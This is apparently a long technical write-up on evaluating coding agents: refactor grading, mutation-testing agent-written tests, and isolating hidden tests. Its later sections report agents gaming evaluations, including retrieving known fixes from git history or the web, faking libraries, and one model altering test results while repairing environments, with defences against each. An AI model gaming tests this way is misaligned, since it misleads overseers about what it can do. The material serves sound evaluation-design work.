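Moving code to a better place was the easiest kind of task, and the four leading agents solved 57–67% of these. Breaking up a large piece of code was harder, and even the two newest models solved only about half of those tasks. Scores also fell as the required change grew, except for a small rise among the largest tasks, many of which are mass renamings.

### How far to trust a model's grades

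The full scores depend on Claude Opus 4.5, which grades the checklists. Raghavendra and colleagues compared grades from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human grades on 200 checklist items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78.

This is good agreement on single items, but a patch has to pass all its required items, so a grader that is right on most items can still get many final verdicts wrong. If passes and failures are equally common, a kappa of 0.88 means the model and the human disagree on about 6% of items. If those disagreements were independent, a list of 17 items would contain at least one disagreement about 65% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁷). The real figure is probably lower, since disagreements tend to cluster on badly worded items and some items don't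 count towards the score.

The 200 items also include the benchmark's questions about code and its test-writing tasks. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for refactors or say how often two people agree with each other. In another check, the model graded 30 answers five times and gave the same grade every time on 99.2% of the items. All 30 were answers to questions about code, and a grader can be consistently wrong. Three newer models from different companies also agreed fairly well with one another, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84.

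A more basic limitation is that the grader's instructions show it the agent's changes only as a list of added and removed lines, along with the task statement and one checklist item. It can detect that the agent didn't remove `tracingEnabled` because the item names that method. It is unlikely to detect a duplicate in a file the agent never touched unless the experts who wrote the checklist included an item that mentions it.

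Some checklist items don't need a model. The k6 checklist includes whether the patch causes a compilation error and whether it modifies existing test files, which a compiler and a file comparison can check far more reliably. It makes sense to use programs wherever possible and save the model for questions such as whether two functions with different names do the same job. For those, Hong and colleagues give a model both versions of the whole project, ask it each question three times and take the majority answer. The model must cite evidence in the code for any failing grade, so a person can check it.

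### Large refactors judged by tests alone

*SWE-Bench ProMax* usually covers larger refactors than *SWE Atlas* but judges them only with tests. Its builders searched GitHub for changes whose descriptions contained the word "refactor" and kept 170 of 29,782 candidates. The tasks use seven programming languages and change 262 lines on average. One involves 244 files of NASA's flight software.

The builders required every original change to modify test files as well as other code, so many of the tests probably depend on the new structure and would fail on an empty patch. But the construction steps in the paper include a test run only on the developers' finished refactor, not on the untouched code. An evaluator who copies the method should also run the tests on the untouched code, because if they all pass there, an agent could pass the task without changing anything.

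GPT-5.2 solved 41.2% of the tasks with an agent program called OpenHands, the best result, but only 21.8% with mini-SWE-agent, so the score reflects the surrounding program as much as the model. Shi and colleagues, who built the benchmark, attribute most failures to incomplete refactoring. About 90% of the developers' patches changed 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the patches from the two agents they examined changed about 10 or fewer. The agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other code that depended on them.

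A patch that changes fewer files can still be complete, so the file counts alone don't prove that the refactors were unfinished. That explanation does fit the *SWE Atlas* results, where even the best models missed some of the files that needed changing. Tests can detect a missed file if it breaks something, but not a leftover copy of code that still works. A pass on *SWE-Bench ProMax* is therefore weaker evidence of a finished refactor than a full pass on *SWE Atlas*.

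### When a refactor makes the code slower

Two versions of a program can return the same results and still differ greatly in speed. Wang and colleagues measured this with 60 tasks. In half of them the agent has to speed up code in its original language, and in the other half it has to rewrite the code in Rust or Go. Six models attempted each task three times, for 1,080 attempts in all.

Each patch must first match the old code on the hidden comparisons. The benchmark then times both versions on several workloads and uses the smallest speed-up. Running times vary even when the code hasn't changed, so the researchers also timed the old code against itself 50 times per task. A speed-up counts only if it exceeds this random variation, so the new code typically has to be at least 7% faster.

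| Result | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the program's behaviour | 306 | 28.3% |
| Preserved behaviour but ran slower | 208 | 19.3% |
| Preserved behaviour, with no measurable speed-up | 237 | 21.9% |
| Preserved behaviour and ran faster | 329 | 30.5% |

One patch made a C++ image parser about thirty times slower, and another more than halved the speed of a dictionary lookup in TypeScript. Both would have passed a check that tested only for correct output.

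Across the 60 tasks, the share of attempts that preserved behaviour had almost no relation to the share that achieved a speed-up, with a rank correlation of 0.042. But that figure combines two kinds of task. When agents worked within the original language, they preserved behaviour in 86.5% of attempts but succeeded overall in only 17.8%. In rewrites they preserved behaviour in 57.0% and succeeded in 43.1%, largely because Rust and Go are faster languages. This difference lowers the overall correlation, so the two abilities could still be related within each kind of task. With only 60 tasks, a modest overall correlation is also possible. The count of slower patches is stronger evidence that an evaluator can't infer speed from preserved behaviour.

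The benchmark also tries to filter out patches that do nothing. For code that stays in its original language, it compares the structure of the two versions, ignoring comments and spacing. Renaming one variable would get past this filter, but it wouldn't produce a measurable speed-up. A refactor meant to tidy the code can't rely on a speed-up to show that the work was done, so it still needs the structural checks. It also needs a timing check if the code runs often enough for users to notice a slowdown.

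## Judging a test suite the agent wrote

When the agent's job was to write tests, the evaluator runs them on a program known to be correct and on mutants of it, as when checking hidden tests.

The number of tests reveals little about how good they are. This one runs the median function but never looks at the result:

```python
def test_median():
    median([1, 2, 3])
```

A test that calls a function without checking the result passes on every version of the function that doesn't crash on the test's input. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) measured how often coding agents write such tests. The study searched test files in 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in 2,807 public projects, looking in the added lines for patterns that usually indicate a check. In 80.2% of 86,156 test-file patches, it found no explicit check or only a weak one, such as a check that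 a result exists. The others compared a value with the expected one, or looked for a particular error, type or element.

The 80.2% figure probably overstates how weak agents' tests are. The search covered only added lines, so a small edit to an existing test file counts as having no check even if the file already contains many. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The weak category also includes tests that only check whether something is true, which is enough for a function like the shop's free-shipping rule. On the other hand, an equality check counts as strong even if it compares the wrong thing. The data also end in July 2025. A text search like this is an easy way to find suspicious test files, but the evaluator has to run the tests on defective code to find out what they catch.

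### The procedure

The agent first submits its tests with a list of the ones it added or changed. Raghavendra and colleagues call this list a manifest and have a language model compare it with the patch. The evaluator runs only the listed tests, because the project's older tests would also kill mutants and the agent would get credit for those kills.

Next, the evaluator runs the listed tests several times on the correct program and discards any test that fails or gives varying results. The share that remains is the validity rate:

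V = valid tests / all tests the agent wrote

The evaluator then takes a set of mutants that the agent has never seen, removes as many equivalent mutants as possible, and runs the valid tests on the rest. The mutation score, M, counts only the mutants that a valid test kills.

Invalid tests must be removed first because a test that always fails would kill every mutant. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its definition of a kill, which requires the test to pass on the original program and fail on the mutant.

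The validity rate (V) and the mutation score (M) need to be considered together because either is easy to maximise alone. A test that never checks the result has a validity rate of 100% but catches almost no injected defects. A suite with a high mutation score and a validity rate of 70% catches many defects, but three in ten of its tests fail on a correct program. Each time a test fails, a developer has to work out whether the test or the program is wrong.

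In the benchmark *TestSuiteBench*, agents write tests for whole applications. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) run each suite three times on the correct program. They also tell the agents to write many small tests instead of one huge one, because if a test makes 30 comparisons and one is wrong, the evaluator discards the other 29 too.

As with hidden tests, running the suite a few times filters out only the least stable tests. If ten tests that each fail 1% of the time stay in the suite, at least one will fail by chance on about 10% of the mutants (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and each of these failures looks like a kill. When only one test kills a mutant, that test is worth rerunning on both the mutant and the correct program.

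### A suite that runs every line and misses half the defects

Suppose an agent writes two tests for the median function. One expects 2 for the list [1, 2, 3], and the other expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. Together they run every line of the reference solution, including the one for odd-length lists and the one for even-length lists.

The evaluator has four mutants. The first returns the lower of the two middle values for even-length lists. The second replaces `/ 2` with the integer division `// 2`, which rounds down. The third skips the sorting, and the fourth returns the mean. The table shows what each version returns for the agent's two lists, a third list, and an empty one.

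| Version | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 1, 3, 2 | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Error |
| Lower middle value | 2 | 2 | 2 | Error |
| Integer division | 2 | 2 | 2 | Error |
| No sorting | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Error |
| Mean instead of median | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | Error |

The agent's tests kill the first two mutants and miss the other two, for a mutation score of 50%. Both lists are sorted and evenly spaced, the same weakness as in the user's original example. A third test with the list 10, 1, 3, 2 kills the remaining two mutants.

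Suppose the agent's third test had instead expected `None` for an empty list. The task statement doesn't ask for that, and the reference solution raises an error. The test therefore fails on the reference solution, and it also fails on all four mutants. An evaluator who forgot to discard it would report a mutation score of 100%. With the test removed, the validity rate is two out of three and the mutation score is still 50%.

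The test with 10, 1, 3, 2 would also score 100% by itself, although it never runs the line that handles odd-length lists. None of the four mutants has a defect confined to that line.

Real suites have the same gap between running code and checking it. Xiong and colleagues examined the existing tests of ten widely used agent programs, focusing on the code that handles a language model's output. Kimi Code's tests ran 92.83% of the lines in that code but killed 70.94% of the mutants made there. Aider's tests ran 53.87% of the lines and killed 35.10% of the mutants.

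### One stub and a checklist

In the test-writing tasks of SWE Atlas, the only injected defect is a stub that an engineer writes by hand for each task. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves call the check a "coarse necessary signal".

Agents still write tests that a stub can pass. One task uses paperless-ngx, a document management program that can also process e-mail. In the stub, the function that applies a mail rule contains only `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which both messages had already been read, so the rule had nothing to do. The test checked that the function returned 0, that a call counter was still at 0 and that both messages were still there, so the stub passed. The reference tests use messages that the rule has to act on. One starts with three messages in the mailbox and checks that one is left after the rule deletes the others.

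Some useful tests also get no credit when evaluated against a stub, because the stub passes them. GPT-5.4's test would catch a real defect that made the program process old messages again, but it can't fail on a stub that never processes any. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents too rarely test what a function should leave alone, and a stub that does nothing passes tests of that kind. To credit those tests, an evaluator has to plant a defect that makes the code do too much.

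A checklist makes up for some of this. A language model grades about 17 items per task, as it does for refactors. Only the items on how completely the tests cover the request count towards the score. Others, such as whether the tests are in the right folder and use the project's helper functions, are only for information. In one task, the agent tests how k6 divides a fixed number of iterations among simulated users when one of them is slow. One required item is that the test compares the slow user's exact number of iterations with the expected number.

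To pass a task, the agent needs an accurate manifest and must pass the stub check and every required checklist item. GPT-5.4 in Codex did best, passing 44.36% of tasks. With mini-SWE-agent, models passed the stub check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the checklist. The checklist therefore catches many flaws that the stub check misses and subtler mutants could catch, but it depends on a grader that reads the tests without running them.

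### Tests that reproduce a reported bug

A test-writing task can also start from a bug report. The agent must write a test that fails on the current code and will pass once the bug is fixed. Such a test confirms the report and later helps to check the fix. SWT-Bench (2024), which shares three authors with *TestSuiteBench*, benchmarks this task using reports from 12 projects. The evaluator runs the agent's tests on the buggy code and again with the developers' fix to check whether they are fail-to-pass tests.

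The agent is at a disadvantage here because it has no correct program to run its tests on. In the original median bug, the code returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A correct test that expects 2.5 fails on this code, but so does a mistaken test that expects 2. The agent would need the fixed code to tell the two tests apart.

A test that passes this check can still be very narrow. The test for 1, 2, 3, 4 reproduces the median bug, but a patch that returns the mean would also pass it. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also runs the agent's tests on mutants of the fix. The benchmark has 800 tasks, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 300 from projects in nine other languages, with 2,636 mutants in total. The agent either writes a test suite from scratch or repairs an incomplete one.

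They report two main measures. The verification rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code. The detection rate is

RDR = Σ |M_gen \ M_base| / Σ |M \ M_base|

M is the set of mutants for a task, M_base contains the mutants that the existing tests kill, and M_gen contains those that the agent's suite kills. The backslash means "without", and the sums run over all tasks. An agent that repairs a suite thus gets credit only for additional kills. When an agent writes a suite from scratch, M_base is empty and the detection rate is an ordinary mutation score.

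Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the seven models, all from 2025. It reached a verification rate of 40.40% and a detection rate of 71.71% when writing Python suites from scratch in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 20.40% and 39.09%. The models scored higher when repairing a suite, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 59.20% and 81.15%.

Verification rates can be this low even when most of the individual tests are right, because the whole suite has to pass on the fixed code and one bad test fails it. If each test independently has a 96% chance of being valid, a suite of 20 tests has only a 44% chance of being entirely valid.

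The detection rates are harder to trust. Sun and colleagues describe no step that discards invalid tests before they count kills. Without such a step, a suite that fails on the fixed code could get credit for every mutant, just as the test for the empty list does. Even the best model's new suites failed verification on about 60% of the tasks, so this could greatly affect the results.

### What makes the mutants harder

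Sun and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to make the mutants. The agent could change only files that the developers' fix had changed, and each mutant had to compile and fail at least one fail-to-pass test. A model then wrote ten test suites for the task. The researchers ranked the mutants by how many of these suites missed them, and kept the top half of those missed by more than three.

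They compared these mutants with two simpler kinds, using test suites that the models wrote from scratch in mini-SWE-agent. The averages below cover all seven models.

| How the mutants were made | Average detection rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 71.04% | 75.43% | 72.16% |
| A model shown examples of defects | 55.01% | 69.52% | 50.18% |
| An agent, followed by selection | 39.81% | 63.70% | 33.33% |

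The harder mutants separate the models much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder were about 3 points apart on rule-based mutants and about 30 points apart on the agent's mutants. But the drop from 71.04% to 39.81% doesn't show that models miss 60% of realistic bugs, because the researchers selected mutants that model-written tests had missed.

Tests that are too narrow may also get credit for killing some of the mutants. One of the agent's five strategies includes changing only the wording of an error message, for example from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A test can catch that change only by checking for the exact message. Unless the bug report specifies the wording, a suite that misses this mutant is better than one that kills it.

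Other mutants expose a real weakness in the tests. Babel, a JavaScript compiler, had a bug that made it reject valid code after a function whose parameter had a default value. The developers' fix resets part of the compiler's state after every function's parameters. One mutant resets it only after complicated parameters, such as those with default values. Qwen3-Coder's test repeated the bug report's example, which has a default value, so the mutant passed. A Claude model's test used a function with no parameters and caught the mutant.

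Sun and colleagues argue that weak tests also limit how well agents fix bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with its own tests and 81.60% with the developers' tests. Some of that gain is probably real, but the developers' tests also determine whether a task counts as solved, so an agent that can read them can fit its patch to them.

### One defect for each requirement

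Egashira and colleagues give the agent only a specification, without the code or a working program, and have it write a test suite for a whole command-line application. The 165 applications come from the benchmark *ProgramBench* and range from small utilities to the database SQLite.

They derived each specification from the application's reference tests, typically 679 of them, then had agents use it to write both a program and a test suite. Whenever the specification caused a failure, another agent corrected the passage responsible. They repeated this until the specification caused less than 5% of the failures of the generated tests.

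The mutants come from the same specification. For each section, the researchers choose up to six reference tests. For each test, an agent changes the program so that the test fails, ideally without causing any others to fail. The researchers then refine the best three mutants per section and drop any that still fail many unrelated tests. This leaves 74 mutants per application on average, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test.

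Such a narrow mutant can easily be unfair. If the reference test for a tool called hostctl adds three domain names, a mutant could fail on those three names and work for all others. An independent author would have no reason to test those names, so their tests wouldn't kill the mutant. The researchers therefore tell the agent to break the rule itself. The fair version of this mutant drops every domain after the first, whatever the names are.

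In 20 applications, the mutants were too easy to kill because the specification had copied an error message that included a line number from the program's source code. The number was different in every mutant, so one test of the exact message could have killed them all. The researchers replaced the line number with a placeholder.

This table compares the design with the other two. The best results aren't comparable with one another, because the tasks and the defects differ.

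| | Raghavendra and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Egashira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent tests | Chosen functions or scenarios | The behaviour in a bug report | A whole application |
| What it can run | The correct code | The buggy code | Only programs it writes itself |
| Defects | One stub per task | About three mutants per task | 74 mutants per application |
| Effect of an invalid test | The task fails | Verification fails; the effect on detection is unclear | The evaluator discards the test |
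| Best result | 44.36% of tasks passed | 40.40% verified and 71.71% detected | 55.5% of mutants killed |

### Valid tests that miss half the defects

Egashira and colleagues also had each model write the application from the same specification and ran the reference tests on the result. The last column of the table shows the share of those tests that passed.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by its own program |
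|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

An evaluator who looked only at validity could hardly tell GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's suites killed a third more mutants.

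Many of the suites were too small. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 80% fewer. In SWE Atlas, by contrast, Raghavendra and colleagues found that better models wrote fewer and more precise tests. The two findings are compatible because SWE Atlas tasks require tests of a few scenarios, so extra tests add little, while a specification with dozens of requirements needs at least one test for each.

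The suites also left out combinations of inputs. The code-search tool ast-grep has a command that accepts several paths, and one mutant ignores every path after the first. Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and killed this mutant. Sol tested it with only one path, so the mutant survived. In other cases, the agent tried the right input but barely checked the output. Another mutant of ast-grep writes a completion script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, which is also true of the wrong script.

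Remaining ambiguity in the specification doesn't explain the low scores. When Sol could also run the correct program, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. It made fewer wrong guesses about the correct output but didn't test many more of the cases that would expose defects. The amount of detail does affect the score, though. On 30 applications, replacing the specification with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%, so a score obtained with thin documentation reflects the documentation as well as the agent.

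More reasoning effort helps, with Sol's score rising from 31.3% at its lowest setting to 46.5% at its highest, for about five times the cost. Pooling test suites from different models helps less. The suites of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together killed 59% of all 12,130 mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone. Some agents planted defects to check their own tests without being told to. Opus 5 did this in 33 of the 165 applications, and Sol in none.

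The results of Egashira and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that agents can build software they cannot verify. A pass rate of 92% and a mutation score of 55% aren't on the same scale, because most of the mutants have a defect that only one reference test in hundreds detects. A program can also get many cases right with one piece of general code. For example, a loop over the paths handles two paths as well as ten, but a suite catches a broken version only if its author thinks to test more than one path.

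There is no human baseline either. The reference suites kill every mutant because the researchers built the mutants around them. Xiong and colleagues studied ten agent programs whose own test suites killed an average of 33.60% of mutants in the code that handles model output, ranging from 3.58% to 70.94%. Those mutants were rule-based and the programs were different, so we can't use the figure to rank people against agents. But it suggests that 55% wouldn't be unusually low for software in everyday use.

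### How precise a mutation score is

Mutants are a sample of the possible defects, so a mutation score has a margin of error. If n mutants are independent and the suite kills a share p of them, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The typical application in *TestSuiteBench* has 67 mutants. A suite that kills 37 of them scores 55%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so its true score for defects of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 67%.

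The real margin is probably wider, because up to three mutants come from each section of the specification, and an agent that overlooks a section is likely to miss all of them. In the extreme case, where a test suite catches either all of a section's mutants or none, the typical application has only 23 independent units, one per section, and the margin grows to about 20 points.

To compare two suites, the evaluator should run both on the same mutants and count the mutants that each suite kills and the other misses. Suppose one suite kills 37 of the 67 and the other kills 33. If the first kills 9 that the second misses, and the second kills 5 that the first misses, the suites differ on 14 mutants. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the first suite is better.

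Over 165 applications, luck with individual mutants mostly cancels out, so Opus 5's lead of about five points over Astra is stronger evidence than the same lead on one program would be. An evaluator judging a single suite can't average across programs, and needs about 380 independent mutants for a margin of error of 5 points at a score near 55%.

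## Keeping the tests hidden while the agent works

Hidden tests lose most of their value once the agent can read them. For a bug fix, the evaluator has to hide the tests and the reference solution. For a new test suite, the evaluator also has to hide the mutants and any tests the developers wrote. In a refactor, the agent can get every correct result by running the old code, so the evaluator can hide only which inputs the tests use and how they check the code's structure.

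Leaving the test files out of the repository is easy, but the developers' fix may still be in the project's later history, on a public website or in the model's memory. Every verdict the evaluator gives also reveals a little about the tests.

### Cleaning the environment

Suppose the median function belongs to a public project whose developers fixed the bug last year. The project's history, which records every change, contains both their fix and their tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which the researchers left the full history in the agent's workspace. The bug description hinted that something had stopped working after an earlier change, and the agent decided to look for the original fix in the history. The researchers don't consider this malicious, since a developer would do the same. Their remedy is to delete the history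 and start a new one with only the buggy version.

This is the safest option, but it also removes older history that could help someone understand the code. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) keeps the older history and removes only the fix and everything after it. A later review of 386 run logs found five in which the agent had opened an old change to a file that the reference solution also modifies. Removing those changes would have altered the task.

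Evaluators can easily miss later history when cleaning a repository. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that its set-up removed this history from Python projects but not from projects in any other language. Eight models were run on 300 tasks before and after the fix. No model's score rose, and the largest fall was 8.0 points, for Claude Opus 4.7. How much a leak raises scores also depends on the prompt. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), four Qwen models scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro when instructed to consult the project's history, which still contained later changes.

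A fix can also survive outside the project's history, in a newer installed copy of the project or in files left over from building it, and a version number may show that a later release exists. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, mentions a run in which the installed copy of a program was newer than the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug there, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and started looking for the fix. The evaluator should remove such copies, along with any passwords or access keys and any links in the task statement that lead to the original discussion.

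After cleaning the stored history, the evaluator has to check that later versions are gone, because removing the labels that point to them can leave them in storage. *Code Isn't Memory* searches the stored data after cleaning and cancels the run if anything from a later version remains. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) take more precautions in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 Python projects, so an uncleaned history would contain the answer to every later request. They rebuild the stored history from scratch, run a scripted check in a fresh container, work through a checklist for what a script might miss, and confirm that the developers' own patches still pass at every step.

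Cuadron and Gupta also found that GPT-5.6 had compromised some of the environments before any agent under test used them. The model had repaired environments that failed the acceptance check, and an audit showed that some of the repaired ones contained the names of hidden tests or altered test results to pass. They discarded all 32 flagged environments. They also moved the acceptance check to a separate container, because it had run inside the environment it was meant to certify.

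### Closing the network

Cursor, which also develops its own model, Composer 2.5, measured how often agents look up fixes online. An auditing agent read the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Claude used the public web as a source in 57% of all runs and the project's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history, blocked all network access except to a list of package registries (sites that distribute software libraries), and ran the benchmarks again.

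| Model | Benchmark | Score with access | Score without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

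The leak changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Among the four models on SWE-bench Multilingual, removing access moved Claude Opus 4.6 from fourth place to second and Composer 2.5 from second to fourth.

Opus 4.8 seems to have been able to solve about three quarters of the tasks in that 63% without retrieving a fix. Runs with a retrieved fix account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but closing access lowered the score by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues found a similar result on SWE-Bench Pro, where a leading model had copied the published fix in 351 solved tasks. When they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). Both estimates are rough, because Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent and some tasks may have failed because the agent couldn't download something it legitimately needed.

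Habits also differ between models and set-ups, so an evaluator who has measured one agent's habits can't assume that the next agent shares them. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs by Dan and colleagues.

Dan and colleagues leave the network open while they prepare the container and close it while the agent works, except for the connection to the model. They reopen it for grading because 32 tasks download software during their tests. They also turn off any web search that runs outside the container, since blocking the container's network doesn't affect it. Cursor's list of permitted registries is more convenient for the agent, but a registry may carry a later release of the project the agent is fixing. Installing everything the task needs in advance avoids that risk.

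### Saving the work before adding the tests

The evaluator should put the hidden tests in a container only after the agent has finished and the evaluator has saved its work. Cuadron and Gupta learned how much this order matters when they ran one of their experiments twice. The experiment tested whether agents find it harder to build on their own earlier code than on the developers' code, when both have passed the tests.

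The first version graded each finished request by adding its hidden tests to the agent's own container. The tests stayed there, so an agent starting the next request could read the tests for all the earlier ones, though never those for the behaviour it was about to add. The second version took a snapshot of the agent's work before any hidden material entered the container, and graded a throwaway copy.

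For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with reliable data from both versions, visible tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points, about equally on both kinds of code. The gap under study changed by between −0.4 and +1.5 points depending on the model, which is within the margin of error. The comparison therefore still held, but the success rates themselves were too high. A leak leaves a comparison unaffected only when it helps both sides equally, and Cursor found that some models can benefit much more than others.

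The evaluator can grade a patch in this order:

1. Stop the agent and save its changes as a patch.
2. Compare the test files with the originals and record any differences.
3. Start a fresh container from the same frozen environment and apply the patch.
4. Restore the evaluator's own test files and settings, then add the hidden tests.
5. Run the tests, store the results outside the container and delete the container.

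Step 2 has to come before step 4, because restoring the test files destroys the evidence that the agent changed them. Such changes can be legitimate, since agents often add tests for their own fix, and some correct patches need to update a sample file that the tests read. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which the old grading program failed a patch because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests would also change. Restoring the files first removed this error.

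The fresh container in step 3 discards everything the agent changed outside its patch. When Dan and colleagues still graded in the agent's container, a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any of the project's code. Some real agents that couldn't download a library made a fake one, and their work passed in the original container but failed in a clean one. Grading in the agent's container can also reject good work. In a separate experiment graded that way, 13 runs failed because the agent had rebuilt a component with a different software version than the grader used.

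When the two containers give different results, Dan and colleagues grade the patch twice more in clean containers and take the majority result. A clean container doesn't help if the patch itself contains a fake library, so they also search the patches for imitations of outside software.

During grading, the submitted code and the hidden tests must run in the same place. Cuadron and Gupta therefore run the code under an account that can't read the stored tests, and fail the whole submission if it alters any protected test file or setting. A test counts as passed only if it reports a pass, so a skipped or missing test counts as a failure.

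They checked the grader the way an evaluator checks a hidden test, by running it on submissions whose correct verdict they already knew. All twenty deliberate attempts to defeat it scored 0, and all five legitimate but unusual submissions scored 1. This shows only that the grader withstands the attacks someone thought of. Even a perfectly isolated grader can't stop a program from treating certain inputs as special cases.

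### Reviewing the run

Some agents find the answer in ways the evaluator didn't foresee, so a person or a program has to read the logs. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team removed later history from its training tasks and disabled the network wherever a task didn't need it. Its review still flagged 4.3% of attempts for retrieving material related to the solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Another 21.1% searched the project's history but passed slightly less often than average, which suggests that removing the later history had left little to find.

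The review therefore has to distinguish between looking for an answer and getting one. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler rule when the researchers couldn't switch off an agent's access to history. Any successful run that used either of two common history commands counts as a failure. This rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it also fails agents that read the history for ordinary reasons and found nothing useful. Dan and colleagues instead search the logs for downloads that returned content and for changes to installed software.

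If an agent found the answer during a run, the result shows little about whether it could have solved the task without it. An evaluator who wants to measure that ability should close the leak and run the task again, since counting every such run as a failure would underrate an agent that can solve two thirds of those tasks without the answer. An evaluator who only has to accept or reject one patch can still use a retrieved fix if it is correct and the project's licence allows it.

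A clean review is also limited by what the reviewer looks for. Cuadron and Gupta scanned 26,355 logs with 14 kinds of detector, had a sample judged more closely, and confirmed no case in which an agent had defeated the grader. That is reassuring, but an agent could still have used a method that none of the detectors covers.

### Fixes that the model remembers

Isolating an agent can't remove what its model learned in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. One separate model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the details in its questions. All three of the questioned models could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from the task for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one task when given only its identifier.

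*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how common this is. Human experts divided each task's description into small pieces and revealed them one at a time to the model, which had no access to the code. They checked whether its answers included details it hadn't yet received. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and the model could recall the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

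A model's memory of its training data helps most when the tests require something the task statement omits. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the statement never explicitly asks for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

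Remembering code doesn't always raise the score. Cuadron and Gupta gave models the first 40% of a change from their benchmark and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the changes almost word for word, and Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1%. But Fable did nearly as well (14.5%) on other old code from the same projects, and no model completed the projects it remembered measurably more often than the others. The margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. The benchmark's task statements also name the functions that the tests use, so memory probably helps less there than in the Django task.

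The most reliable remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. An evaluator who must publish tasks can protect the files with a password and add a canary string, a unique marker that lets model developers exclude the files from training. OpenAI recommends both, but a canary string works only if developers filter for it. A task from a company's unpublished code carries much less risk.

### What repeated verdicts give away

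An agent can also learn about the tests from their results. Even if it learns nothing, each extra submission is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. If each wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong patches passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

An agent that learns from its failures can do much better than chance. Suppose ten hidden tests each depend on a separate choice between two options. If the agent sees the result of every test, it knows which choices to reverse and can pass on its second submission. If it sees only how many tests passed, it can change one choice at a time and pass within 11 submissions. If it sees only "accepted" or "rejected", it may need up to 1,024 submissions.

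The table compares the remedies for an agent that submits up to ten wrong patches, each with a 5% chance of passing any one set of tests.

| Remedy | Chance of accepting a wrong patch by luck | What the remedy does and costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | The agent can also fit its work to the results |
| One submission | 5% | The agent can't repair an honest slip |
| Only "accepted" or "rejected" | 40% | Slows fitting but doesn't reduce luck |
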